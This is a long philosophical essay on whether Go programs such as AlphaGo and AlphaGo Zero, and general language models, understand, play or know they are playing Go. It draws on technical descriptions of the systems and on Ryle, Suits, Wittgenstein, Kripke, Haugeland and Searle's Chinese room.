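# Does a machine that wins at Go know it is playing Go? Understanding and intentionality in game-playing and language systems

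## The machines that win at Go, and what is being asked about them

Philosophers of mind and of artificial intelligence ask whether a machine that wins at Go knows that it is playing Go. The question became more pressing in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. AlphaGo took in board positions and output moves, but it had no means of saying what game it had won, or that it had won. General language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can name Go, state its rules and explain its terms, but published evidence suggests they play it poorly unless someone trains them for it. Philosophers disagree about whether either kind of machine understands the game, has any states that are about it, or plays at all. They disagree partly because people use the phrase "knows it is playing Go" to mean several different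 things.

Go is a board game for two, usually played on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and each tries to control more territory than the other. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes it from the board. A move that leaves an opposing group with a single liberty, and so threatens to capture it next turn, is an *atari*. The game ends when both players pass. The rules are short, but a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. For this reason, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, ruled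 out searching every line of play to the end.

### How AlphaGo arrives at a move

That paper analyzes a single move from an informal game in which AlphaGo played Black against Fan Hui, then the European champion. The program received the position as a stack of 19-by-19 grids of numbers, much as an image-recognition system receives a picture. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which uses a stack of 17 grids. One holds a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 everywhere else, and another does the same for the opponent. Fourteen more repeat that pair for the seven preceding positions, because Go forbids certain repetitions and the current stones alone don't show which positions have already occurred. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The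 program needs this grid because White gets extra points for moving second, which the board doesn't show.

The grids then go into neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. AlphaGo's policy network turns the grids into a probability for each legal move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what a strong human had played next, and it predicted the human's move in 57% of the positions held back from training. The value network estimates, as a single number, who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself (self-play). An earlier attempt that used many positions from each human game had failed because the network memorised how those games ended and did badly on new ones.

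A tree search combines the two networks. The program simulates thousands of continuations, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the earlier continuations that passed through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. A move with a P of 0.40 therefore starts with a large bonus, but after nine visits the ratio has fallen to 0.04, and an untried move with a P of only 0.05 has a larger bonus. The search first tries moves a strong human might make, then gradually favours those with better average results.

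When a continuation reaches a position new to the tree, AlphaGo scores it in two ways. It takes the value network's estimate, and it also plays the game out to the end quickly, using a much cruder move-picker. It then averages the two scores and uses the result to update every Q along the line. When time runs out, the program plays the move the search has visited most often. In the game with Fan Hui, the search also produced a most-visited line, in effect a forecast of what each side would do next. Fan Hui played a different move, but in his later commentary he preferred the one AlphaGo had forecast.

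The version that played Lee Sedol in Seoul had larger networks but worked in much the same way, and it won by four games to one. Its best-known move was the 37th of the second game. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, describes it as a breach of very old Go wisdom that struck experts as spectacular, threw Lee Sedol off and soon proved decisive. People often cite the move as a sign of creativity. The program chose it using visit counts, as it chose every other move in the match, but this doesn't show whether the move was creative, since a human's best ideas presumably also come from the same processes as the ordinary ones.

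Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined more than 100 million positions a second and evaluated them by criteria that its engineers had written with the help of grandmasters. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue in its match against Fan Hui, and it had learned to evaluate them through training.

### AlphaGo Zero and the win-or-loss signal

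AlphaGo Zero trained without the human games that AlphaGo had started from. It used a single network to produce both 362 move probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, and a value v between −1 for a sure loss and +1 for a sure win. It also dropped the fast playouts. During training, it ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

Training begins with random weights, so the first games are random play. For every position in a game of self-play the program stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move (π) and, once the game is over, the result from the point of view of the player whose turn it was (z, which is +1 or −1). It then adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity smaller:

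(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows with the gap between the predicted result and the real one. The second grows as the network's move probabilities p depart from π, which is usually the better guide because the search has looked ahead. The third keeps the weights from becoming too large. A better network improves the search, which then produces better targets for the next round of training. Apart from the result, DeepMind supplied only the rules (legal moves, their effects, how to score a finished game), the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. It did not program in the ideas that capturing stones is usually good or that corners are worth having.

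In about three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. Under the conditions of the Seoul match, it then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained separately for about 40 days and 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Two side results help clarify what "the machine" is when people ask what it knows. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did (54.3% against 49.0%) but played worse, so AlphaGo Zero's strength does not consist in imitating people. The researchers also had the larger network play without search, taking its most probable move each time. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about three games in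 four, the network alone rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185, so the superhuman skill comes from the network and the search together.

The same paper credits the program with "a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", including influence, territory and the life and death of groups. It describes as surprising that the program understood ladders only late in training. A ladder is a chase that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn about it in their first lessons. The evidence comes from the program's games. At three hours it captured stones greedily, as a beginner does, and by 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once. This is good evidence that its play came to fit the concepts, but the paper does not discuss whether "understanding" is the right word for that fit or only a convenient one.

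### A machine that can talk about Go

The other test case is a general language model, a network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can play a board game through text alone. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a game of Go as a list of coordinates (Black at Q16, White at D16 and so on) and asked for the next move. They used 1,000 positions and counted a move as correct if it was among the candidates listed by KataGo, a strong open-source Go program.

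Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 34.3% right, OpenAI's o1-mini 27.3% and DeepSeek-R1 17.6%. A small network trained to imitate human beginners got 67.4%. These language models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better. Public arenas don't test this. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, the Game Arena platform of Google DeepMind and Kaggle offered chess, poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026, but not Go.

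Special training closes the gap. Ma and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on 10 million positions that KataGo had annotated, along with worked reasoning from mathematics and programming, and then rewarded it for moves that KataGo rated highly. The result, LoGos, scored 88.1% and explains its choices in ordinary prose. Ma and colleagues consider its play comparable to that of human professionals.

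LoGos's prose is less reliable than its moves. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, trained the model further on Go terms and commentary, then built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the placement of one stone. A certain move is an atari in the first position of each pair but not in the second. The model labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. When it wrongly called a move an atari, it preferred that move to a better alternative in 90.8% of the cases where its estimates gave a clear preference. When it correctly withheld the label, the figure was 50.0%. The model's use of "atari" is therefore associated with its choice of move, even though it often doesn't match the position on the board. Chen and colleagues studied only one model after one course of training, and they did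 not test whether the label affects the choice.

Chess has more recent results. LLM Chess' *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* reports that in its developer's first attempts, language models could not beat an opponent that moved at random. Chessdom reported on the first Game Arena event in August 2025, an exhibition won by OpenAI's o3, in which models played from text with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. Zommers's *LLM Go Tournament* estimates that the best model in that text-chess ranking was still below the median human on the chess site Lichess. In February 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported a significant improvement, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on top, and cited mentions of pawn structure and king safety in the models' written reasoning. This is Google's interpretation of its own models, and LoGos gives reason to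 be careful about inferring understanding from vocabulary.

An unsigned ranking site, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts GPT-6 Astra at medium effort at 1864, about the level of a decent amateur. That is a little above the 1816 it gives a program that imitates human players rated about 1900. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra rests on 14 games and could be off by 200 points in either direction, and fifteen entries in the table rank higher. Language models were still making more basic mistakes not long ago. The site lists a December 2025 game between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 that ended in a forfeit for an illegal move.

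### What "knows it is playing Go" could mean

The language model can discuss Go, which the Go program cannot do, but as far as anyone has measured, it plays much worse. "Knowing that it is playing Go" can mean four different things, and which system looks like the better candidate depends on which one is meant.

- Skill. The system can do what a good player does: find strong moves in positions it has never met. AlphaGo Zero has this by any ordinary measure, although researchers have since found ways to make superhuman Go programs lose.
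- Aboutness. Some of the system's internal states are about Go, that is, about stones, groups, threats or territory, and are not merely numbers that people can read that way.
- Recognition. The system represents that what it is doing is a game of Go, and not a puzzle, a simulation or a real conflict. AlphaGo Zero's input has grids for the stones and a grid for whose turn it is, and none for what kind of activity this is. A language model's prompt usually contains the word "Go".
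- Conscious understanding. There is something it is like for the system to see that a group is in trouble, as there is for a human player.

Skill, recognition, aboutness and consciousness are different properties, not four grades of one thing. Recognition requires aboutness, because a state that represents the activity as Go is already about Go. Skill does not obviously require recognition, and neither of them obviously implies consciousness. Much of the philosophical argument is about whether a high enough level of skill requires aboutness. Lyre similarly treats a system's capacity to teach itself, its generality and the grounding of its symbols in what they mean as different dimensions, so a machine can have a high degree of one and none of another.

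Two terms from philosophy are central to that argument. One is intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining in Seoul is about the weather in Seoul, even if the belief is false. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection to doing things on purpose. A program might pick its moves on purpose, in some minimal sense, and philosophers could still dispute whether any state inside it is about Go.

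Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material that plays the role. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes wincing, complaint and efforts to get away, so a silicon creature with such a state would be in pain. Likewise, whether a machine knows it is playing Go depends on how its states are causally related to its inputs, its moves and one another, which researchers can at least begin to investigate. John Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to show that no program could be enough for understanding, however its states are related.

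Both "knows" and "playing" are contestable in the phrase "knows it is playing Go". Someone who thinks that playing a game requires accepting its rules, or wanting to win, may deny that AlphaGo plays Go at all.

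## Playing a game: rules, skill and commitment

Whether a Go program plays Go depends partly on what playing requires. Skill is the obvious requirement, but philosophers have also proposed that a player must accept the rules, belong to a community of players, and care somewhat about getting it right. AlphaGo plainly has the skill, but it is much less clear that it meets any of the other requirements, or that human players always do.

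### Knowing how and knowing that

AlphaGo Zero cannot state any of the rules of Go. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would not have counted this against its knowing how to play. He distinguished knowing that, which is knowledge of facts, from knowing how, which a person shows by doing something well. Knowing that a group without liberties is removed from the board is an example of the first. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that a person who acts intelligently must first consult a fact or maxim and then apply it. People can consult maxims well or badly, since they may pick an irrelevant one. If doing it well required consulting a further maxim, a player would never get as far as making a move. Ryle also imagined a boy who learns chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they accept.

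REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a post on a research project's blog, objects that the program's knowledge is entirely implicit. People can discuss Go, write about it and explain what they know, whereas AlphaGo beats them with no idea how. But Ryle's boy can't explain himself either, and strong players often make moves they find hard to justify in words.

Ryle thought an intelligent performer must not only get good results but also apply standards to what it is doing and correct itself by them. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a drilled circus seal performs without a slip, but he called neither intelligent. A Go program is harder to classify than the clock, because its search drops moves that turn out badly in simulation, which is a kind of self-correction, and it can handle positions nobody drilled it on. But DeepMind supplied the standard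 it applies, and the program cannot examine that standard.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They pointed out that "she knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical form as "she knows where to find a doctor", and what she knows in the second case is a fact. They concluded that to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that one could do it that way. This doesn't require being able to do it, since a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that she can't perform herself. But pointing at a cyclist and thinking "that is a way to ride" isn't enough for knowing how to ride, so Stanley and Williamson added that the knower must think of the way under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, as something to do. Critics have objected that this condition in effect brings back the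 requirement of ability.

On Ryle's account, a Go program can know how to play if its skill is flexible and self-correcting enough, whether or not it has beliefs. On Stanley and Williamson's account, it has to know a fact, so something in it must be about a way of playing Go, and winning alone can't establish that. The accounts also differ over a language model that correctly explains how to make an atari but can't find one on the board. On Ryle's account, the model doesn't know how to make one, while on Stanley and Williamson's it may know the relevant fact and lack only the practical way of thinking about it.

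### Accepting the rules

The philosopher Bernard Suits held that playing a game requires an attitude as well as an ability. Wittgenstein had claimed that games have no single feature in common, and Suits replied in *The Grasshopper* (1978) with a definition that has four conditions.

The player must be trying to bring about a result that can be described without mentioning the game. In golf, the result is that a ball is in a hole. In Go, it is roughly that one colour occupies and surrounds more points on the board than the other. AlphaGo Zero picks its moves by how much they seem to contribute to such a result, so it meets this condition if trying means steering towards an outcome in varied circumstances. If trying requires an intention, it is still an open question whether AlphaGo Zero meets the condition.

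The player must also use only the means that the rules permit. AlphaGo Zero does so because DeepMind's code removes illegal moves from its options. A language model that plays through text can make illegal moves, and some have forfeited chess games by doing so. Because it can break the rules, the language model is the better candidate for *obeying* them.

The rules must forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Carrying the golf ball to the hole would be quicker than hitting it, and a Go player would win sooner by placing three stones at a turn or sweeping the opponent's off the board. This condition is about the game, so it holds whether a person or a machine is playing.

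Suits's remaining condition is the lusory attitude, in which the player accepts the rules just because accepting them makes the activity possible. Suits allowed for players to have other motives as well. A professional plays for prize money and still accepts the ban on moving twice in a row, because without such rules there would be no Go to play. AlphaGo Zero fails this condition more clearly than any other. To accept a restriction for a reason, a player needs some grasp that things could be otherwise, and nothing in the program's inputs or training distinguishes a rule of Go from a law of nature. A language model can write that it accepts the rules for the sake of the game, but whether that sentence expresses any attitude is as disputed as whether the model understands Go.

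Suits's condition may be too strict. In *how to play a game*, Lantz counts a small child who barely understands the rules as a player, and also a dog that plays fetch, though probably neither accepts rules in Suits's sense. He still excludes AlphaGo, which he compares to a card that lists the best action for every hand in blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't, because it is a strategy, and strategies don't play games. The dealer isn't playing either, since she must draw or stand as the rules dictate, and the players can stop the game if she makes a mistake. The casino is playing, because it chose to offer the game, picks its stakes, and can notice the results and quit.

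Lantz considers AlphaGo a very complex strategy. His evidence is that a mediocre amateur can beat KataGo repeatedly with the same trick, while the program never notices that it keeps losing to a weak player. KataGo's developers do notice, care and change something, and Lantz counts this response as playing. He regards the gap as an engineering problem that someone may solve, and distances himself from Searle's view that it is a matter of principle.

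Lantz is more convincing about a finished program than about one in training. AlphaGo resigned the one game it lost to Lee Sedol once its estimate of its chances had fallen far enough, so it did register losing within a game. It did not respond to losing from one game to the next, but a program training by self-play does, because the results change its weights and therefore its strategy. If a player is something that notices it is losing and changes how it plays, the best candidate is AlphaGo Zero together with its training loop, while the loop was running. But Lantz also seems to require that a player be able to decide to take up Go or give it up, which neither the program nor the loop could do.

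### Rules that create the game

Searle, best known in this debate for the Chinese room, also gave philosophers their standard account of the rules of a game. He set it out in *Speech Acts* (1969), and Searle (2018) restates it. A regulative rule governs something people would do anyway, as the rule about keeping to the right governs driving. A constitutive rule helps to create the activity it governs, and typically has the form "X counts as Y in context C". Filling a group's last liberty counts as capturing it in a game of Go, but arranging pebbles the same way on a beach captures nothing. Someone can play chess without following every rule, but they must follow a sufficiently large subset of the rules.

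Searle credits his dog, Tarski, with less than Lantz credits his. Tarski can learn to come when called, which is following a regulative rule, but Searle says he cannot teach him chess. Chess moves exist only insofar as someone represents them as moves, which Searle thinks requires something close to a human language. He concedes that this claim is open to argument and does not argue for it there. Taken at face value, the language requirement excludes AlphaGo Zero as a player but does not exclude the language model, which has as good a claim to a humanlike language as anything that isn't human. Searle would exclude the model too, but he needs a separate argument to do so, namely that its words mean nothing to it.

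*Constitutive Rules and Agency* argues that the rules of chess define a pattern of activity that someone could produce unintentionally, and that people follow the rules only when they produce it intentionally. AlphaGo produces the pattern that the rules of Go define, so the remaining question is whether it does so intentionally. Lorini (2012), in *Can Constitutive Rules Create a Practice?*, adds that rules cannot create a practice such as chess unless people already have a sense of what a game is. AlphaGo Zero received the rules of Go but no information about games in general.

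### The two-minute man

That sense of what a game is belongs to communities as much as to individuals, and some philosophers conclude that nothing outside the community can play. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines a god who creates, in a wilderness, an exact copy of part of England that exists for two minutes. One inhabitant does just what an English mathematician does when calculating. Wittgenstein asks whether this man is calculating, and whether we might call the same two minutes something else if what came before and after them were different.

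Lyre takes the implied answer to be that the man is not calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics around him. He applies the same reasoning to AlphaGo. Without a public practice, nobody can check whether a player is following the rules, so there are no rules. AlphaGo doesn't take part in the public practice of Go, so on a Wittgensteinian view it doesn't play Go. Lyre calls Wittgenstein's reflections radical and controversial.

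The premise about AlphaGo is the weak point. Unlike the two-minute man, AlphaGo has a substantial past. It learned from human games and faced human opponents, and in Seoul Aja Huang of DeepMind placed its stones on the board. The Korea Baduk Association then awarded it an honorary ninth dan, the top professional rank. *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) credits Wittgenstein with being the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. If history is what counts, AlphaGo's seems fairly appropriate. AlphaGo Zero has less of this history, since it trained on no human games, but its rules came from the human practice and people judged its results by those rules.

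A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that Go boards also belong to the practice of Go but don't play it. In *Rational Play?*, Feenberg (2016) describes games as social events as well as models of rationality, which players perform together under meta-rules such as sportsmanship. AlphaGo took no part in the social side of the match. It seems to fall somewhere between a board and a player. Unlike a board, it makes moves that people check and learn from, but it can't check the moves people make.

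Wittgenstein did not always take a strict view either. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines two people from a tribe that has no games, who sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game of chess. He writes that anyone who saw this would say they were playing. He then imagines them yelling and stamping their feet instead, in a sequence that could be translated into the same game, and asks whether we would still be inclined to call it a game.

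### A rival game

Saul Kripke drew a more general doubt from Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past additions fit both meanings. Kripke asked what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

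The same construction works for Go. We can define a rival game, Quo, that has the same legal moves and captures as Go in every position that has ever come up, on a board or in a computer's search. In any other position, a stone that fills an opposing group's last liberty is removed, and the group stays. Every game of Go played so far has therefore also been a game of Quo.

The two games could differ in many positions that AlphaGo Zero never reached in training. A full-sized board allows roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. The 29 million games of the program's longer training run, including simulations, reached at most about 7 × 10¹² of them, or about one in every 10¹⁵⁷. So what makes it true that the program plays Go?

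DeepMind wrote the rules of Go into the program's code. The code contains no list of the positions in S, and it would still remove the surrounded group in a position nobody had ever seen, so the program would not behave as Quo requires. But Kripke denied that a machine's behaviour, actual or potential, settles which rules it follows. Machines break down, and an observer who knows only what the hardware does can't tell a fault from a correct step in some other procedure. To call it a fault, the observer needs to know what the designers meant, and the sceptic can then ask the same question about the designers.

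MuZero makes the problem more realistic, because its search does not use the written rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described it in 2020 in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. When AlphaGo Zero's search considers a move, software that encodes the rules works out the resulting board. MuZero instead uses three learned functions. One turns the current position into a collection of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state, and a third predicts move probabilities and an expected result from a hidden state. Training adjusts all three together until the predictions match the search's choices and the outcomes of finished games. It does not require a hidden state to correspond to a board, and the search can consider illegal moves. The surrounding software still used the rules,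 and gave MuZero the legal moves in the actual position and the winner of each game. MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had extended to chess and shogi.

MuZero's search therefore has no line of code for captures that a defender could point to. The network extrapolated whatever it uses instead from a finite number of games, much as Ryle's boy did from the moves that others let stand, and such extrapolations can go wrong in odd positions. KataGo has the rules in its search, yet its network has treated certain encircled groups as safe until just before an opponent captured them. Everyone describes those estimates as wrong about Go, rather than right about a rival game in which nobody can capture those groups. That description is surely correct, but it is correct because of the rules by which people judge the game, since nothing in the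 estimates themselves marks them as errors.

Human players face the same problem. Long explains in *Wittgenstein on Rule-Following* that any person's behaviour is finite and could continue in infinitely many ways, and that their thoughts don't fix the rule either. (He presents this as a misdescription of Wittgenstein's moral, though a helpful one.) If a billion people had each played a 150-move game every day for 4,000 years, they would have reached about 2 × 10¹⁷ positions, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal Go positions. A player who recites the capture rule to herself only adds words that a sceptic can also reinterpret.

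On Kripke's own solution, a community says that someone means plus when her answers agree with its own and it is prepared to rely on her. AlphaGo does about as well as a person by that test. Lyre sets Kripke's doubt aside and assumes that, for all practical purposes, a machine can have knowledge of rules. This seems fair when comparing machines with people, because the doubt applies equally to both. Anyone who uses it to show that AlphaGo isn't playing Go risks showing that Lee Sedol wasn't either. The doubt also reaches beyond games, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that an argument against facts about which rule someone is following may also be an argument against facts about what her thoughts are about.

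### Giving a damn

Unlike AlphaGo, a human player can insist on the rules. If her opponent removes a group that still has a liberty, she looks again and, if she saw correctly, objects and refuses to continue until the stones are back. The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that playing a game requires this kind of commitment. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, chess was his model of a domain that exists through its standards, and his account depends on two recognition skills. A player needs one to identify things in the game, such as a knight or a threat, and the other to tell whether what is happening follows the rules. When the two conflict, she has to find the mistake or admit that this is no longer chess. The paper objects that Haugeland's account makes our whole relation to the world too conventional, but this matters less for Go, whose rules are conventions.

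The commitment is independent of skill. Haugeland (2013), in *remissão referencial*, illustrates this with tools. A person who gouges a wall with a screwdriver misuses it, however cleverly she does it, but an ape can't misuse a stick because no proper use binds it. If AlphaGo is like the ape in this respect, it can play a bad move but can't cheat, and its record against professionals is irrelevant to whether it has the commitment.

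Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". Forty years later, Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls what computers do reckoning, a kind of calculation that can be enormously powerful. He reserves the word judgment for the thinking of someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for getting it wrong. A reckoning system manipulates its representations without caring whether they fit what they are supposed to represent. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the argument to language models and holds that understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. If so, a system that lacks these does not understand Go, however fluently it talks about the game.

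One possible answer is that a trained objective is a stake of some kind. Winning and losing shaped all of AlphaGo Zero's learned weights, and in a match it chooses every move for its chance of leading to a win. Carchidi (2022) reports in *Do submarines swim?* that Jebari and Lundborg go further and credit the program with desires, although they argue that these desires never extend beyond their original context and so can't make it a general agent.

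A stake in winning, however, is not the same as a stake in the game, since cheats also want to win. If an error in DeepMind's scoring code had given the win to whichever side passed first, training would have produced a program that passed at once, and nothing in it would have registered that this was no longer Go. A human player might also exploit the error, but she could refuse to. The program's stake is also short-lived, because once DeepMind stops adjusting the weights, a defeat changes nothing in it. So the answer counts against the claim that nothing matters to a Go program, in a thin sense of "matters", but it doesn't meet Haugeland's demand for commitment to the rules. A language model can at least write an objection to an illegal move, but Haugeland would want to know whether it stands by the objection when doing so means losing.

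### Describing AlphaGo in human terms

Carchidi distrusts language such as talk of stakes and desires. In his paper, he asks why people so readily described AlphaGo in human terms, and he bases his explanation on the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that people study the mind by standards they would never apply to the rest of the body. Nobody thinks that children learn their immune systems, for instance, yet many insist that children learn language without any inborn faculty for it. Carchidi argues that this double standard, "methodological dualism", leads people to underrate human thought. Because they have only a poor idea of what is distinctive about it, he says, they see it in any program that wins at Go. He admits that he can give only a general indication that this happens.

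He concludes that AlphaGo doesn't strategise, even though it won decisively. People can improvise a board and play with stones they find outdoors, while AlphaGo can play only on one kind of board with one set of rules. Following the psychologist Gary Marcus, he adds that AlphaGo Zero was not the blank slate its makers claimed, because they had built in the rules, the tree search, and network layers that detect a pattern wherever it occurs on the board.

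The observations are correct, but they don't prove as much as he wants. If, as Chomsky holds, people are born with rich built-in structures, then such structures can't disqualify a program. And AlphaGo could handle a game played with pebbles if someone entered the position in its usual grids, though it couldn't look at the pebbles and recognize a game of Go.

Carchidi's verdict is also in tension with his title, which alludes to Chomsky's remark that debating whether a machine can think is like debating whether submarines swim. Chomsky meant that the answer depends on how broadly we choose to use a word. If he is right, we learn no more about AlphaGo from the denial that it strategises than from the claim that it does.

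## Syntax and semantics: Searle's argument from the Chinese room

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a program written as a list of simple steps in English for a person to carry out. During the war he had written similar instructions for the human "computers" who helped to decipher German messages, and those workers did not need to know what their procedures were for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the operator of the chess machine need not know how to play chess, or even that the procedure is about chess. He receives a string such as "N–QB7", follows the steps and writes down another string. A chess player reads "N–QB7" as a knight's move to a particular square, but the operator may see only a row of marks.

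In a paper machine, a person produces chess moves by following written rules. That person may not know that they are playing a game, though anyone who copies the moves onto a board can see that it is chess. Turing did not take this as a reason to doubt machine intelligence. In 1950 he proposed what is now called the Turing test, under which a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human being in typed conversation. Thirty years later, John Searle used a similar arrangement to argue that a computer could pass such a test without understanding anything.

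### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to some researchers' conclusion that a program literally understood a story if it could answer questions about it the way a person would. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered such questions. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A human reader who is asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the term strong AI for the general view behind the researchers' conclusion, that running the right program is enough for a mind, so a suitably programmed computer really understands things. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of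 computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle's test was to imagine doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. Locked in a room, he receives a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the characters he returns answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and he is so practised, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

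In the room, Searle also receives stories and questions in English, and answers them as any English speaker would. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands the English and has no idea what the Chinese means. He concluded that Schank's computer didn't understand its stories either, because it had nothing he didn't also have in the room. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood English best, French less well and German less still. But he held that the computer, like his car, understood nothing at all.

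Searle used two terms from linguistics, syntax and semantics, to describe what is missing. Syntax is the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, regardless of meaning. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. In the room, Searle has all the syntax he needs for Chinese but doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

### The chess room and Kurzweil's reply

In 1999 Searle adapted the example to chess when he reviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Much of the review concerns Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Searle wrote that Kasparov was literally playing chess, because he was consciously studying a board, planning and no doubt thinking about what it would mean to win or lose. Searle argued that nothing like that happened inside Deep Blue. Its programmers used symbols to represent positions and moves, but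 the same symbols could just as well have represented baseball plays, dance steps or nothing at all.

Searle then imagined a man who doesn't know how to play chess, locked in a room. He receives symbols that represent chess positions but mean nothing to him, looks up in a book what to do, and passes back more symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside say that he understands chess. Searle disagreed, writing, "The man understands nothing of chess, he is just a computer." He argued that if the man doesn't understand chess by running the program, no other computer does just by running it.

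Kurzweil objected to the last words of that verdict in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed the following month. He wrote that Searle assumes the man understands nothing because he is just a computer, and then concludes that the computer understands nothing. Searle replied that this was not his reasoning. His point was that he doesn't understand Chinese and couldn't come to understand it by carrying out a program. Searle is right that the argument isn't circular. In the chess version, the man's ignorance is part of the set-up, before he uses the book. But it is easy to read Searle's wording as Kurzweil did, and the set-up alone doesn't establish that the man would still be ignorant after following the book. Searle expects readers to see that he would be once they imagine the case.

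Kurzweil also saw a contradiction in a system that answers convincingly in Chinese without understanding Chinese, since a competent questioner would soon unmask it. This takes for granted that good answers require understanding, which is what Searle denies. Kurzweil added that the book would run to billions of pages and the man would need millions of years. Searle answered that he had never supposed anyone could finish the job, only that no number of such steps would add up to a meaning. (Kurzweil's main objection, that the man is only one part of a larger system, is a version of what Searle called the systems reply.)

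Searle wrote that nobody could digest a pizza by putting it into a computer simulating digestion. Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest it, and that he was proposing "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, which would have its causal powers. Searle thought the phrase ambiguous, because his pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in the answers it produces but not in the conscious thinking he does to reach them. A program that matches a grandmaster's moves is equivalent to the grandmaster in the same limited way, and Kurzweil's phrase doesn't establish any further equivalence.

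### A room for Go

Suppose that a woman who has never heard of Go sits in a room with AlphaGo Zero's weights printed in a long row of books. Someone passes in 17 sheets of paper, each with a 19-by-19 grid of ones and zeros. She multiplies the entries by numbers from the books, adds up the products, replaces negative totals with zero, and repeats this with the results, layer after layer, until she has 362 probabilities and one number between −1 and 1. Following further instructions, she alters the grids and starts again, sometimes changing a connected patch of ones to zeros. She keeps a tally and finally hands out the number of the entry with the most marks. Outside, someone places a black stone on the matching intersection. The patches she erased were captured groups in lines of play that the program searched.

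The smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two networks needs roughly eight billion multiplications to evaluate one position. A person in Searle's room doing one multiplication a second would take about 250 years to finish them, and a move based on 1,600 simulations could take her 400,000 years. With enough time, she could beat Lee Sedol without knowing that there was a game, an opponent or a board.

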